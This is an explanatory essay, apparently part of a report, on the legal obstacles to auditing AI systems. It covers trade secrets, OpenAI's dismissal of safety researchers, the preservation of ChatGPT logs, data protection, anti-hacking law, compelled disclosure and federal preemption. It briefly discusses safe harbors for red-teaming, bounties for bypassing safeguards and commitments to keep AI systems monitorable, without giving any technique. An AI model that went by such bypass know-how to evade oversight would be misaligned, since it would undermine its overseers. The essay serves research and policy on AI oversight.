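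An internal audit team can start work before an outside auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement. It can follow a model from its first training run, talk to the engineers every day and return a month later to see whether they fixed a fault. It is also less risky for the company to show its own staff the weights or an unredacted incident report. For models the company never releases, the internal auditors may be the only people outside the development team who know enough to ask questions.

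An internal auditor's direct access to the board matters most when managers don't want to listen. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. An internal auditor could have taken those concerns to a board committee. The board might not have acted, but managers could not have kept the concerns from it.

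Illinois will also require large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. A director or officer accused in a report will not receive it. Internal auditors could compare the reports with their own findings, and an outside auditor could ask to see what the company did about each report.

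Internal auditors are still employees, however, and their employer decides their pay, budget and career prospects. They usually have no right to publish their findings, so if the board rejects their advice for commercial reasons, regulators may never hear of it. A company should therefore not be able to substitute an internal audit for an independent one, even if its own team knows far more about its models.

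An outside auditor can still use internal auditors' work after testing some of it. Suppose the internal auditors checked 400 requests to use an unreleased model and found that managers had properly approved them all. The outside auditor could recheck a random 60. If 20 of the 400 approvals were improper, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But this works only if the list of 400 is complete, so the outside auditor would also need to check it against the system's access log.

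Gomez and colleagues compare teams of employees, teams from outside firms, and mixed teams. Outside specialists could fill gaps in a small team, but the company should not then hire their firm for its independent audit. US law already prohibits accounting firms from providing internal audit services to public companies whose accounts they audit. The Accord contains no such prohibition, and whether Illinois prohibits this arrangement may depend on what counts as a "financial interest".

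## Which legal rules obstruct auditing and observation?

Laws written for other purposes can stop an audit even when the auditor has the skill, the budget and the company's consent. Suppose university researchers want to test the screening system by reading its training data, examining the records of rejected applicants and submitting invented CVs through the retailer's website. Trade-secret law may protect the training data, data protection law limits which applicant records the retailer can keep and share, and the website's terms may forbid invented applicants. In the US, a state that ordered the provider to publish information about the system could face a free-speech lawsuit, and Congress could override the state's law.

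### Trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law applies a similar test, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The screening model's weights and training data would probably qualify. Without such protection, fewer companies would spend years assembling a dataset that rivals could quickly copy.

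Neither law bans outside testing as such. The Directive lets people study and test a publicly available product unless a valid contract forbids it, and it excuses those who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. But an auditor usually needs things that only the company can supply, and the company can claim that they are secret.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a company can cite trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the check worked, the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets. The court held that the agency could not decide for itself whether to withhold the information. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which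 would weigh the two sides' interests. The same procedure would suit audits, because a neutral reviewer can reject an exaggerated claim of secrecy without exposing a genuine secret.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators, notified bodies and others who help apply the Act to keep the trade secrets they learn confidential, including source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. These rules probably make companies less reluctant to share their files, but they may also prevent people who doubt an authority's conclusion from ever seeing the evidence for it.

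Companies have a reason to claim too much information as trade secrets. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, concerns an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to explain large price rises to a state department. The department publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023 the total exceeded 10,500, according to their trade association, and the department had not published any of them.

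The manufacturers argued that publishing a secret would take their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The Ninth Circuit rejected this challenge to the law as a whole. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception and no company could reasonably expect absolute protection. A legislature that wants audit results published should therefore write such an exception into the law before companies hand over any information.

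xAI made a similar argument against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Its complaint called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but PPC Land reports that xAI had described its own in such general terms that the court could not tell whether they were distinctive. Regulators could ask for the same precision. If the screening provider had to justify each redaction separately, it could defend a list of data suppliers more easily than a pass rate.

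What an auditor may publish usually depends on the audit contract, which can make all non-public information confidential, not just trade secrets. A clause that broad would forbid an auditor from reporting, for example, that 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones passed, even though this doesn't reveal how the model works. The safest remedy is to agree before the audit starts that the auditor may publish the criteria, the number of tests, the results and any refusal of access.

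### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also bind the employees an auditor wants to question. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

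OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further detail.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

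The public evidence does not establish whose account is right. OpenAI may have allowed contact with METR in general but objected to particular messages, in which case both accounts could be partly true. Either way, employees at any AI company will say less to evaluators if they cannot tell which answers might get them fired. In the letter quoted in Bot Mutiny, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

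Employees who disclose secrets to private evaluators such as METR have little legal protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but METR is neither. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with authority to act, but it does not list private evaluators.

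The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. A written agreement could support such a promise by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator, listing the subjects that need clearance, and barring the company from punishing anyone for an answer within those limits. The agreement would also help a company show that a breach was real.

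### Keeping records and deleting personal data

An auditor wants the retailer to keep everything, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. This protects applicants, because a file of rejected CVs contains home addresses, gaps in employment and sometimes illnesses, which a thief or a curious manager can misuse years later. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months gives the retailer a legal reason to hold them for that long, but it must justify any longer period by the system's purpose or another legal need.

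The copyright litigation over ChatGPT shows how courts handle the same conflict on a much larger scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan later combined its case with similar ones. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers to look for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, so evidence was disappearing during the case.

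| Date | Decision | Records affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise delete | Most consumer conversations until 26 September 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample | 20 million conversations |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider | The same sample |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order | The same sample |
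| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce older output | 88 million logs |

For more than four months, deleting a ChatGPT conversation, even one about a private matter such as a divorce, did not erase it. The users affected were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article.

The 20 million logs are a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excludes business and university accounts. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricts what the plaintiffs can do with the logs. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk despite these safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Some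 risk must remain at this volume, because if the software missed identifying details in just 0.1% of the conversations, 20,000 conversations would still contain them.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected this. The offer would have exposed far fewer private conversations, but it would have left the plaintiffs dependent on OpenAI's search. If, for example, 2,000 of the 20 million conversations reproduced an article and the search found only 1,200, the plaintiffs would have no way to discover the other 800. An auditor who accepts a company's selection of relevant logs has the same problem.

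The dispute over missing records continues. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) describes the publishers' demand that OpenAI retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang also ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and postponed a decision on penalties. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

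The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, is still open. In September the parties asked Stein to decide it without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and would soon take up the question.

A regulator could avoid such an emergency order by deciding in advance what companies must keep. The retailer might keep full records for the required period, then a random 10% with names replaced by codes, along with monthly totals. Suppose it receives 12,000 applications a year from younger people and 3,000 from older people. The sample would contain about 1,200 younger applicants and 300 older ones. If 30% of the younger group and 20% of the older group pass, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. An auditor could still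 find the discrimination years later. But nine out of ten rejected applicants could no longer have their cases examined, so the full records should last at least as long as the period for bringing a complaint.

### Sensitive data in bias tests

Someone has to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether the screening system disadvantages them. The GDPR forbids companies from using data on health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so the retailer's earlier comparisons needed only an ordinary legal ground.

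The ban exists because such data have often been used to exclude people. A retailer that records disabilities to test for bias could also use the records to reject disabled applicants. Asking for consent may not get around the ban, since people who want a job may feel unable to refuse.

The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this was strictly necessary. The 2026 amendments kept the strict-necessity test but extended the permission to deployers, such as the retailer, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

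Some of these safeguards make independent checks harder. A university team that wanted its own copy of the data would probably count as another party, though a contractor working under the provider's instructions might not. If the provider corrects a bias and then deletes the data, a later auditor can't repeat the original test. Before deleting the data, the provider could let auditors run their own calculations on the full set. It could also keep the counts for each group, which identify nobody if the groups are large enough.

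### Anti-hacking law and terms of service

Researchers who cannot get records from a company can test its service from outside. The union, for example, could pose as invented jobseekers and question a chatbot. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. The law is meant to protect computers from intruders, but many websites' terms of use ban false profiles and automated data collection, and researchers feared that breaking those terms would be a crime.

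In *Sandvig v. Barr*, computer scientists wanted to run almost the same test as the researchers in the hiring example. They planned to create fictitious jobseekers and employers on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In March 2020 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a public website's terms of service would not violate the Act's access rules. The planned research was therefore not a crime, so the court dismissed the case. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

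The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether a written policy can make an area off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

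In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research or conduct such as creating fictional accounts on hiring websites. The policy protects researchers from prosecution only while the department keeps it, and it doesn't stop companies from suing for breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit concluded in 2022 that a company called hiQ was probably not hacking when it scraped public LinkedIn profiles, but a trial court found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

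A company may be able to obstruct research without going to court, by cutting off researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind the Ad Observatory, which also cut off their access to its advertising library. Facebook had threatened legal action over the project's browser plugin the year before. It said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. Privacy was a real concern, since an academic's app had earlier harvested Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But a senior official at the Commission wrote publicly that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

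*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and co-authors in March 2024, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, protect privacy and report flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts, and an independent body such as a university would decide who qualifies or hear appeals. The second promise matters because automated moderation may ban both a criminal who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and a researcher who does so to test it. Independent review would let companies protect researchers' access while still blocking criminals.

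Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay rewards for reports of some safety flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes, published standard wording that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI research. But each company decides what its programme covers, and one that pays for ways to bypass its safeguards may offer nothing to a union that finds that older jobseekers get worse advice. A promise by the developer of a language model also would not bind the screening provider or the retailer.

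A statute could protect good-faith testers from every company at once. The EU has partly done this. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to platform data, and in its case against X, the EU treats a blanket ban on scraping as a breach of the act. But neither of these covers someone testing a retailer's application form.

### Free speech and duties to report

American courts treat an order to speak as a limit on free speech, much like an order to keep quiet. Whether the order survives often depends on how strictly a court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising, face the more lenient intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A still easier test applies to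 required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

California lost such a case over AB 587, which required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested political questions. The reports were therefore not commercial speech, and the requirement to file them would probably fail strict scrutiny.

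California had replied that it was only asking for transparency. The court asked, "transparency into what?" It suggested that the state could ask whether a company moderates certain categories of content without making it define those categories, or require a sample of removed posts without reasons for the removals. It did not decide whether such laws would be valid. A sample of posts would arguably be more useful to an auditor than the company's definition.

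xAI's challenge to AB 2013 has gone better for California so far. The law asks for a high-level summary of training data on 12 topics, including the sources, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The trial judge found that this information helps customers compare products and so is probably commercial speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI had only a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to PPC Land, and it needed to show that it was likely to win. The judge also noted that the evidence did not yet show whether the law demands more than necessary.

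xAI has appealed. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's own brief, filed in July, which asks for a relaxed test for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. xAI also sued Colorado in April over its AI Act, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes.

A duty to admit an auditor may be easier to defend than a duty to publish. The screening provider would open its records and the auditor would write the conclusions, so the provider would not have to define unfairness or tell the public anything. The *Stolfi* decision offers some support, because it distinguishes reports to a government agency from statements that a company must make to the public or to another private party. Businesses already report chemical use, executive pay and injuries from medical devices to agencies. The Ninth Circuit thought it sounder to reserve strict scrutiny for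 reports that force a company to express a political or ideological view, but it did not have to settle this because Oregon's law survived either way.

*Stolfi* was not about auditors, and its distinction could also work against them. Giving documents to a state inspector would be reporting to government, but Illinois requires the auditor to be a private firm, so a court might treat the duty to give it documents as a duty to make a statement to another private party. The duty might still survive, because the decision quotes with approval a 2005 case in which another appeals court upheld a requirement that drug-benefit managers disclose conflicts of interest to their private clients, calling it routine disclosure. But the Illinois rule that developers publish a summary of the audit would still be a duty to publish.

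The wording of the questions matters too. In another California case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that required online businesses to report on risks of harm to children. The law required opinions about harmful content, and keeping the reports confidential did not change the result. A frontier developer's assessment of catastrophic risk also contains opinions, though whether a model can help someone make a virus is closer to a factual question. A legislature would be safer asking the screening provider for pass rates by age than for its opinion on whether its product is fair.

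The US Constitution's limits on searches also apply to compulsory access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners could be punished for refusing before they had a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. An audit law that lets government inspectors demand records should therefore probably include a quick way to challenge a demand.

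The Supreme Court may soon change the rules on compelled reports. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the Oregon drug case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, says the court does this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. If the court took the case and applied strict scrutiny to reports that go to an agency, the ruling could endanger state laws that require reports on AI, as well as those that require reports on drug prices.

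### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override a state audit law by passing a conflicting one, even if the state law had survived every lawsuit. Supporters of such an override, called preemption, want one national set of rules so that a developer does not have to prepare different reports and audits for California, New York and Illinois. Critics fear that Congress will remove the state rules and put little in their place.

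In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new wording by November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge to block one.

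The proposals in 2026 have mostly combined an override with federal duties:

- A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the duties would vary with the size of the developer.
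- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these or the draft that Anthropic circulated in October. The state laws therefore stand for now, but an audit firm deciding whether to hire staff for Illinois's 2028 audits cannot be sure the work will exist.

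The timing of a federal override could matter as much as its content. If a three-year override covering the Illinois law took effect in January 2027, it would remove the audits for 2028 and 2029. If the federal replacement needed two years of rule-making, nobody would have to audit a frontier developer during that time. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until an equivalent federal one starts. It could also set a national minimum and let states require more, though developers would still face different rules in different states.

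If Congress overrode state and local AI rules, the effect on ordinary systems would depend on the scope of the override. A law limited to frontier models would leave New York City's hiring audits in place, but one that covered every state and local rule on AI could end them, even if Congress designed the replacement to address biological weapons and included nothing about job applicants.
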